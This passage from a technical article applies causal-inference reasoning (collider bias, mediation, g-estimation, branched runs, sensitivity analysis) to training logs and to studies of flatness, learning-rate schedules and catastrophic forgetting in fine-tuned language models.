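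The test doesn't fully support this conclusion, because it correlates trace and grade across a whole group without matching the runs on loss. The researchers acknowledge this and, in a follow-up analysis, compared pairs of runs whose losses differed by less than 0.01 nats. The flatter run had the better grade in 57% to 77% of pairs, depending on the group. The strongest result was 17 of 22 pairs, with a p-value of about 0.008. This p-value overstates the evidence, since one run can appear in several pairs and this was the best of four groups. The data suggest a small and uncertain advantage for flatter models on the task they were trained for, and the researchers also call the effect weak.

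Even a firm advantage for the flatter models in these pairs would have more than one possible explanation. Models were flatter when the learning rate was high relative to the batch size, and those settings may affect the grade in ways other than through flatness. Luck could also contribute, because the researchers measured loss and grade on the same 200 examples. If the settings that gave flatter models also tended to raise the loss, a flatter run would have needed more luck on those examples to match a sharper run's loss, and the same luck would have raised its grade.

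Their rule for including runs also filters on loss, since a run had to reach a lower loss than the model it started from. In the main sweep, this excluded only 38 of 1,008 runs, all at the highest learning rate. The filter could hide what happens at that rate but is unlikely to distort comparisons at lower ones.

The choice of models matters more. Among nine models before fine-tuning, the rank correlation with the grades was −0.90 for the trace and only −0.35 for the loss. But larger models had both a smaller trace per parameter and better grades, and after accounting for size, the correlation for the trace was only about −0.15. The loss correlated weakly with the grades because the comparison mixed two families, and on some tasks Llama models had lower loss but worse grades than Qwen models of similar size. The two families were pretrained differently, so we can't rely on shared data to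 remove hidden causes when comparing them.

Training length also affects a model's abilities through paths other than its loss on the task. The loss on held-out examples was lowest after about two epochs and then rose, while the grades held steady or improved through eight. A run stopped before the minimum can therefore have the same loss as one stopped after it, even though the two models are very different. The longer run is often worse at following general instructions. On IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys explicit instructions, one Qwen model scored 0.73 after two epochs on the customer-support task and 0.34 after eight. Across runs of different lengths, sharper models had slightly lower IFEval scores at a given loss. Longer training could both increase sharpness and make a model forget how to follow instructions, so this doesn't show that sharpness causes the forgetting.

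Comparing two optimizers gives a better indication. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on each task, once with Muon and once with AdamW, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss. The Muon models were flatter on all four tasks, by factors of 1.2 to 2.8, and scored an average of 0.09 higher on IFEval. The Muon and AdamW models got about the same grades on the customer tasks. Because this comparison doesn't require holding the loss fixed, it estimates the total effect of the optimizer, although from only one run for each optimizer and task. Muon may preserve general abilities because it finds flatter regions, or the two effects may be independent.

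### Experiments that change the flatness

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that seeks flat regions of the loss. At each step it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, used SAM to pretrain models with 20 to 150 million parameters. They then fine-tuned the models and measured forgetting, defined as how much fine-tuning raised the loss on the kind of text used in pretraining. They compared forgetting between models that had learned the new task equally well.

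In models with 60 million parameters pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on computer code raised the loss on the pretraining data by about 0.5 after pretraining with AdamW and 0.1 after pretraining with SAM. Because the amount of pretraining was the same, this comparison gives the total effect of SAM. Watts and colleagues then tested whether SAM merely learns more slowly, and so acts like stopping early, by comparing checkpoints with the same loss before fine-tuning. SAM still led to less forgetting.

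This comparison also equalizes loss by varying the amount of training. After the same amount of text, SAM's loss was similar to or higher than AdamW's, so at equal loss the SAM model had usually trained on at least as much text. AdamW models became more fragile with more training. If SAM models do too, comparing them at equal loss understates SAM's advantage.

Some experiments can show, without matching models on loss, that a training choice affects the task score other than through the loss. Suppose the choice raises both the loss and the task score. If a higher loss doesn't itself improve the score, the mediated effect ab is zero or negative, and the direct effect c must be at least as large as the total effect c + ab. Estimating the total effect requires no adjustment for loss, so the estimate has no collider bias.

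Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) found in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* that models with higher pretraining loss can score better after fine-tuning. They pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and kept the learning rate constant after warmup, where developers normally lower it. Pretraining loss was 0.071 higher for the smaller model and 0.127 higher for the larger one than with the best decaying schedule. After fine-tuning, their average scores were 0.3 and 1.1 points higher, respectively, than with any decaying schedule. The 0.3-point gain is small, since the decaying schedules differed from one another by 0.9 points. But the constant rate also gave better results after 2 trillion tokens of pretraining and in tests that added an intermediate training stage.

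Weight decay can have a similar effect. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), a model with 1 billion parameters had a pretraining loss of 2.609 with a weight decay of 0.1. Raising the weight decay to 0.3 and 1.0 increased the loss to 2.621 and 2.706, yet both models did noticeably better after fine-tuning. The paper also reports that lower loss usually goes with better scores, so these models are exceptions.

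Watts and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger model. They trained copies of an existing 1-billion-parameter model on another 50 billion tokens with either SAM or AdamW. The SAM copy had a slightly lower average score on standard tests, 42.9 compared with 43.2. But after fine-tuning on three datasets of math and instructions, its scores fell by 22% to 35% less than the AdamW copy's. On a fourth dataset, about music, SAM did not reduce forgetting.

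Training choices therefore do affect later tasks in ways that the pretraining loss doesn't capture. Flatness is a plausible route, and Watts and colleagues tested it more directly than the earlier studies. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, the original loss should rise by roughly

½ × ‖Δ‖² × curvature along Δ

SAM and higher learning rates both reduced this curvature. The formula usually overestimated the forgetting, and its errors grew with longer pretraining, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction. The direction Δ also depends on the pretrained model, so the curvature isn't a property of that model alone.

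The evidence that a falling learning rate makes models sharper is mixed. Yano and colleagues found a trace two to three times as large with decaying schedules as with a constant rate. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports a direct test on the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3. The researchers trained from one late checkpoint for 2,000 more steps, either at a constant learning rate or with a decay to zero over the second half. They expected the decay to increase sharpness, but the two sharpness curves were similar. They say 2,000 steps were probably too few for a reliable answer.

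A stronger test of flatness would vary it in several ways. If flatness mediates the effect on forgetting, SAM, a higher learning rate and a shorter decay should all reduce forgetting in proportion to how much they reduce the curvature. Researchers should compare all the models from each method, because selecting models with equal flatness would introduce the same kind of bias as selecting models with equal loss.

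## What the cases share and how to decide whether to adjust

In each of the six cases, the analyst holds the loss or gradient norm fixed, or uses data already filtered on one of them. The cases differ in the role that number plays and in the experiment that would replace the adjustment.

| Case | Question | Role of the loss or gradient norm | What holding it fixed creates or hides | What would settle the question |
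|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients of different layers | Does one layer drive another? | The gradient norm is a sum that includes both layers | Creates a negative correlation and can hide a shared driver | Clipping one layer separately and measuring the others |
| Late rise in gradient norm | How much does a lower learning rate reduce the loss? | The gradient norm is a shared effect of learning rate and batch difficulty | Misstates the benefit and can hide an effect of weight decay | Two branches from one checkpoint with the same batches |
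| Loss spikes | Was bad data or an unstable model to blame? | The loss selects the steps that engineers examine | Creates an association between the causes, depending on how they combine | Replaying suspect and ordinary batches from several checkpoints |
| Warnings of spikes | Does a high gradient norm lead to spikes? | The loss determines the spike history, a mediator and shared effect, and which steps survive | Can hide or reverse the effect of the gradient norm | Rescaling gradients at random and keeping every branch |
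| Image classifiers | Which settings and measures explain the generalization gap? | The loss is a mediator for settings and a confounder for measures | Ties training time to the settings | Repeating the comparison at a fixed number of steps |
| Language models at equal loss | Does a training choice affect later tasks apart from the loss? | The loss is a mediator, and a shared effect of the choice and luck | Hides the benefit that comes through the loss and can reverse the sign | Total effects of choices that raise both the loss and the task score |

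### Biases that are certain and biases that need a hidden cause

The layer correlations arise from addition alone. The stopping rule for image classifiers just as certainly makes training time depend on the settings, but this distorts the comparison only if training time affects the generalization gap.

Blocking a mediator doesn't require a hidden cause either, since adjusting always removes the term ab in the linear model.

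The other term in that model, −adu/(u² + s²), is zero unless something outside the log affects both the adjusted metric and the outcome. Collider bias is therefore possible in the learning-rate and language-model cases, but its size is unknown. Among loss spikes, the bias depends on how the causes combine. More data doesn't reduce any of these biases, because a longer log only makes the biased estimate more precise.

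### Five checks before adjusting

An analyst can decide most cases by working through these checks in order.

1. **State the effect you want.** Describe the experiment that would measure it. "Cut the learning rate and let everything else respond" describes a total effect, so nothing that the cut changes belongs in the regression. "Cut the learning rate while a program keeps the gradient norm at 1" describes what Chernozhukov and colleagues call a controlled direct effect, and holding the norm fixed is part of that question.
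2. **Unfold the graph over time.** Give every variable a step number, and include causes that the log doesn't record, such as batch difficulty. If engineers change the learning rate when the loss stalls, the apparent loop becomes a chain: loss(100) → learning rate(101) → loss(102).
3. **Check whether the metric comes from before or after the change.** Smoothing can blur the difference. If each point on a loss curve averages 50 steps on either side, the last 50 points before the change already contain losses from after it. If the runs had different learning rates from the first step, only the loss of the untrained model comes from before.
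4. **Check whether the metric contains the others.** The global gradient norm contains every layer's norm, and a logged total loss may contain penalty terms that the log also lists separately. The remedy is to recompute the total without the parts under study.
5. **Check whether the metric has already filtered the data.** Rollbacks, discarded runs and programs that save only the checkpoint with the lowest loss all do this. Leaving the loss out of the regression doesn't undo the filter, so the analyst has to recover the missing steps and runs.

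A table of correlations can't replace these checks. Luque-Fernandez, Schomaker and colleagues (2018) point out in *Paradoxical Collider Effect in the Analysis of Non-Communicable Disease Epidemiological Data* that a collider can pass the traditional test for a confounder, which is that the variable correlates with both cause and outcome and lies off the causal pathway. They simulated a study of salt intake and blood pressure in which both raise protein in the urine. A researcher who didn't know the physiology could easily mistake the protein for a confounder.

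Putting every logged metric into one regression doesn't avoid the choice of whether to adjust. Shimokawa proves that all the coefficients can be read as causal effects if, for each variable, the others block every back-door path to the outcome. Batch difficulty breaks this condition whenever it affects the outcome and several metrics from the same step.

### When adjusting is right

If engineers cut the learning rate because the loss has stalled, the loss before the cut is a confounder, since it affects both their decision and the later loss. Engineers who don't adjust for it would attribute to the cut differences that existed before it. Adjusting for it also makes the estimate more precise when runs are chosen for the cut at random. If the loss before the cut has a correlation of 0.9 with the final loss (an invented figure), adjusting for it removes 81% of the variance in the final loss,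 so an engineer needs only about a fifth as many runs for the same precision.

A logged metric can also be a proxy for a hidden state. Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, analyzed a linear model with two correlated hidden causes, one affecting the treatment and the other the outcome. In this model, adjusting for a pre-treatment variable never increases the bias if the variable reflects only one of the hidden causes. For example, suppose unstable weights have a correlation of 0.7 with recent loss and 0.5 with the decision to cut the learning rate. By their formula, adjusting for recent loss removes 42% of the confounding.

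When the goal is prediction, an engineer can include even a collider if it makes the model more accurate, as Luque-Fernandez and colleagues note. She does need to have the collider's value when she makes the forecast.

### How large collider bias is

Collider bias is a product of several links, so it is small when the links are weak. Ding and Miratrix extend Pearl's analysis of M-bias to the separate links. If the treatment has no effect and each variable has variance 1, adjusting gives an estimated effect of

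−abcd / (1 − (ab)²)

Here a and b are the links from one hidden cause to the treatment and the collider, and c and d are the links from the other to the collider and the outcome. In the table, every link has the same strength. The columns for two and three links apply the same algebra to simpler graphs. In the two-link graph, both variables under study affect a metric, such as a sum of two layers. In the three-link graph, the learning rate raises the gradient norm, and batch difficulty raises both the gradient norm and the loss.

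| Strength of each link | Two links | Three links | Four links (M-bias) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.042 | −0.008 | −0.002 |
| 0.3 | −0.099 | −0.030 | −0.008 |
| 0.5 | −0.333 | −0.167 | −0.067 |
| 0.7 | −0.961 | −0.673 | −0.316 |

Unadjusted confounding is often worse than M-bias. Ding and Miratrix let the collider also affect the treatment and the outcome directly, as the loss before a learning-rate cut might affect both the cut and the outcome. With all six links at 0.2, the bias was 0.056 without adjustment and −0.0017 with it. When all six links had the same strength, adjusting gave the smaller bias for 75% of the possible strengths and the larger bias only when the links were extremely strong. A correlation of 0.2 between the hidden causes was also enough to make adjusting better when the other links were 0.2. Ding and Miratrix conclude that adjusting for all pre-treatment variables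 is reasonable except in extreme cases.

This supports adjusting for the loss before a change, but not for the loss after it, which the analysis doesn't cover. The reassurance also depends on nearly deterministic relationships being rare, as they are in social science. They are common in training logs, because some metrics are sums of others and a schedule may fix the learning rate at every step.

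For yes-or-no variables, other causes of the collider weaken the bias. Nguyen and colleagues give a numerical version of the party example. Of 100 guests, half ate the tainted sandwiches and ten have the flu, five in each half. If either cause always brings on a fever and nothing else does, flu is 90 percentage points less common among feverish guests who ate the sandwiches than among feverish guests who didn't. If a fifth of the guests with neither cause also have a fever, the difference shrinks to 26 points. By the same logic, a spike detector that also flags many ordinary steps creates a weaker association between bad data and unstable weights among the steps it flags.

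The sign of the bias is easier to predict for regression than for filtering. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if each of two independent causes makes the collider more likely, whatever the value of the other, adjusting for the collider by linear regression makes the causes appear negatively related. They appear positively related if one cause makes the collider more likely and the other makes it less likely. Filtering on the collider can give the opposite sign. In the invented clipping example from the background section, if each cause is present half the time, a high learning rate appears to make hard batches 6 points more common among clipped steps and 30 points less common among unclipped ones. Regression gives a weighted average of these two differences, −25 points.

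### Branched runs

Branching avoids adjustment by giving two copies of a run the same past. To measure the effect of a learning-rate cut, an engineer would:

1. save a checkpoint before the cut, including the optimizer state, the random-number state and the position in the data;
2. start two copies and lower the learning rate in one of them;
3. feed both copies the same batches in the same order;
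4. measure both losses on the same held-out text, at a step she chose in advance;
5. repeat this from other checkpoints and keep every branch, including those that spike or diverge.

The choice of step matters because a cut often lowers the loss immediately but slows later progress. Running an extra copy without the cut shows how far identical branches drift apart from rounding alone.

If she can't run two branches from every checkpoint, the loss before the branch becomes useful. Suppose she has 80 checkpoints from runs with different seeds, 40 with a loss of 2.60 and 40 with 2.50, and can run only one branch from each. She randomly assigns the cut to 30 of the high-loss checkpoints and 10 of the low-loss ones, because she would mostly use it when the loss is high. All branches train on the same batches.

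The cut lowers the loss by 0.04 soon after the branch and by 0.03 at the end. In each of the four groups, half of the checkpoints are in a favorable state that can't be detected from the loss before the branch. This state lowers the loss by 0.04 at both times.

| Loss before the branch | Average final loss without the cut | Average final loss with the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 2.60 | 2.38 (10 branches) | 2.35 (30 branches) |
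| 2.50 | 2.28 (30 branches) | 2.25 (10 branches) |

Without adjustment, the average final loss is 2.325 with the cut and 2.305 without it, so the cut appears to raise the loss by 0.02. This is confounding, since most cuts went to checkpoints that started with a higher loss. Comparing branches with the same loss before the branch gives the correct effect of −0.03 in both rows.

Suppose she also matches branches on their loss soon after branching. Among those that started at 2.60, the only loss that occurs both with and without the cut is 2.56. The branches with the cut reached it from an ordinary state and end at 2.37, while those without the cut reached it from a favorable state and end at 2.36. The cut now appears to raise the final loss by 0.01, and the result is the same for branches that started at 2.50.

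With the same budget, she could instead start two branches from each of 40 checkpoints. Both branches or neither would have the favorable state, and every pair would give −0.03. She wouldn't need to adjust for the loss before the branch, but she could use it to check whether the cut helps more when the loss is high.

### Direct effects from a log

Branched runs can also measure a direct effect if a program holds the gradient norm at the same value in both branches. An analyst who has only a log needs a statistical method. *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2016) recommends sequential g-estimation, a method from biostatistics, to political scientists who control for a variable on the causal pathway and check whether the effect disappears.

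Let X be the learning rate, M the gradient norm, Y the outcome, and Z a logged variable that the learning rate changes and that affects both M and Y. The norm of the weights could play the part of Z. The method, as Zhou and Wodtke (2018), in *A Regression-with-Residuals Method for Estimating Controlled Direct Effects*, describe it, has three steps, given here without interactions:

1. Regress Y on X, M, Z and any confounders from before the change, and note the coefficient of M.
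2. Subtract that coefficient times M from Y, which removes the effect of M.
3. Regress the result on X and the earlier confounders, leaving out M and Z.

An example with invented values shows what this achieves. Z replaces U in the linear model, with a = u = d = s = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.2, and a unit of X raises Z by 0.5. The effect that doesn't run through the gradient norm is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. A regression on X and M gives −0.05, because omitting Z leaves a hidden common cause. Adding Z to the regression gives 0.2, because that blocks the effect that runs through Z. Sequential g-estimation gives the correct value, 0.7.

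The method works only if the log contains every common cause of the learning rate and the outcome, and of the gradient norm and the outcome. If batch difficulty is missing, the method doesn't help. For example, if U is unlogged, X doesn't affect it, and the other values stay the same, the first step gives M a coefficient of 1 instead of 0.5. The final estimate is −0.3, the same as with ordinary adjustment.

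Sequential g-estimation also usually assumes that the effect of M is the same at every level of Z. Zhou and Wodtke relaxed this assumption when estimating the effect of historical plough use on women's share of political positions today, apart from its effect through national income. The standard method gave an effect of −8.64 at average income. When they allowed the effect of income to depend on oil revenue, the estimate became −12.76. To do this, they replaced each Z with the part of it that the treatment and earlier confounders don't predict, so that it was no longer an effect of the treatment. In training, the effect of the gradient norm could likewise depend on the weight norm.

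### When settings respond to the loss

Engineers often change a setting, such as the learning rate, more than once and check the loss in between. The earlier learning rate affects that loss, the loss influences the next change, and hidden causes affect both the loss and the final result. Vansteelandt and Joffe (2014), in *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation*, describe the same problem in kidney patients who take a drug for anemia. The red blood cell level depends on earlier doses and on how sick the patient is, and it influences later doses. A regression on both doses is wrong with or without that level, because omitting it confounds the later dose's effect, while including it blocks part of the earlier dose's effect and conditions on a collider. *Treatment Effect Learning Under Sequential Randomization* (2025) describes a similar problem in online experiments that assign treatments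 repeatedly.

*Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) gives a numerical example of this with a hypothetical cohort of 15,000 people. Each person can be exposed at two times, and a health condition is measured between them. In a training run, the exposures could be two learning-rate cuts and the condition could be a high loss between them. The table compares people exposed both times with people never exposed.

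| Method | Risk if never exposed | Risk if exposed both times |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| No adjustment | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Ordinary adjustment for the condition | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| G-formula | 0.66 | 0.48 |

The exposure is protective, but it looks harmful before adjustment and seems to have no effect afterward. Ordinary adjustment calculates the risk separately for people with and without the condition, then averages the two risks using the condition's prevalence in the whole cohort, which is 48%. But the condition affects 60% of people without the first exposure and only 20% of those with it, so using 48% for both groups removes the benefit of having the condition less often.

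The epidemiologist James Robins developed three methods for this problem. One of them, the g-formula, averages the risks with and without the condition, weighting them by the shares of people who would and would not have it under each course of treatment. For people never exposed, the risk is 0.9 with the condition and 0.3 without it, so the average is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.66. For people exposed both times, the risks are 0.8 and 0.4, so the average is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.48.

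Inverse probability weighting instead weights each person by the inverse of the probability of the exposure they received, given their history. Among people who missed the first exposure and had the condition, only one in ten also missed the second, so each person who missed both counts ten times. In this cohort, the weighted risk for people never exposed is again 0.66. The third method, g-estimation, models how removing each exposure would change the outcome. Sequential g-estimation is a related method.

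All three methods normally require a record of everything that influenced each decision, and they need some runs in similar states to have received different decisions. If an automatic monitor restarts every run above a loss threshold, there are no unrestarted runs above that threshold for comparison. According to Zhou and Wodtke, weighting tends to work poorly for settings with many possible values, which is a drawback for learning rates. Vansteelandt and Joffe consider g-estimation better suited to data in which some groups contain almost no treated or untreated cases, but they note that few applied studies use it.

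### Sensitivity analysis

If the log lacks a common cause and nobody can rerun the training, an analyst can calculate how much the answer depends on it. Take the linear model again, with an adjusted coefficient of −0.3 for the learning rate. The log also shows that the learning rate raises the gradient norm by a = 1 and leaves a variance of u² + s² = 2 unexplained. Only u and d, the effects of batch difficulty on the gradient norm and on the outcome, are unknown. Rearranging the bias formula gives the direct effect:

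c = −0.3 + du/2

| Effect of batch difficulty on gradient norm (u) | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.30 | −0.18 | −0.05 |
| 1 | −0.30 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1.4 | −0.30 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The direct effect is positive whenever du exceeds 0.6. The largest possible value of u is 1.41, because u² can't exceed the unexplained variance of 2.

Ding and Miratrix recommend choosing plausible values from knowledge of the subject. Engineers with a saved checkpoint can do better by running many batches through it without updating the weights and measuring the scatter in the gradient norm. This scatter is an upper limit on u, since some of it may come from features of the batches that don't affect the outcome. If the scatter is 0.5, d would have to be above 1.2 for batch difficulty to make the direct effect positive. Engineers could then estimate d by taking one step from the checkpoint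 with each batch and measuring the outcome, at least for outcomes that respond within a step.
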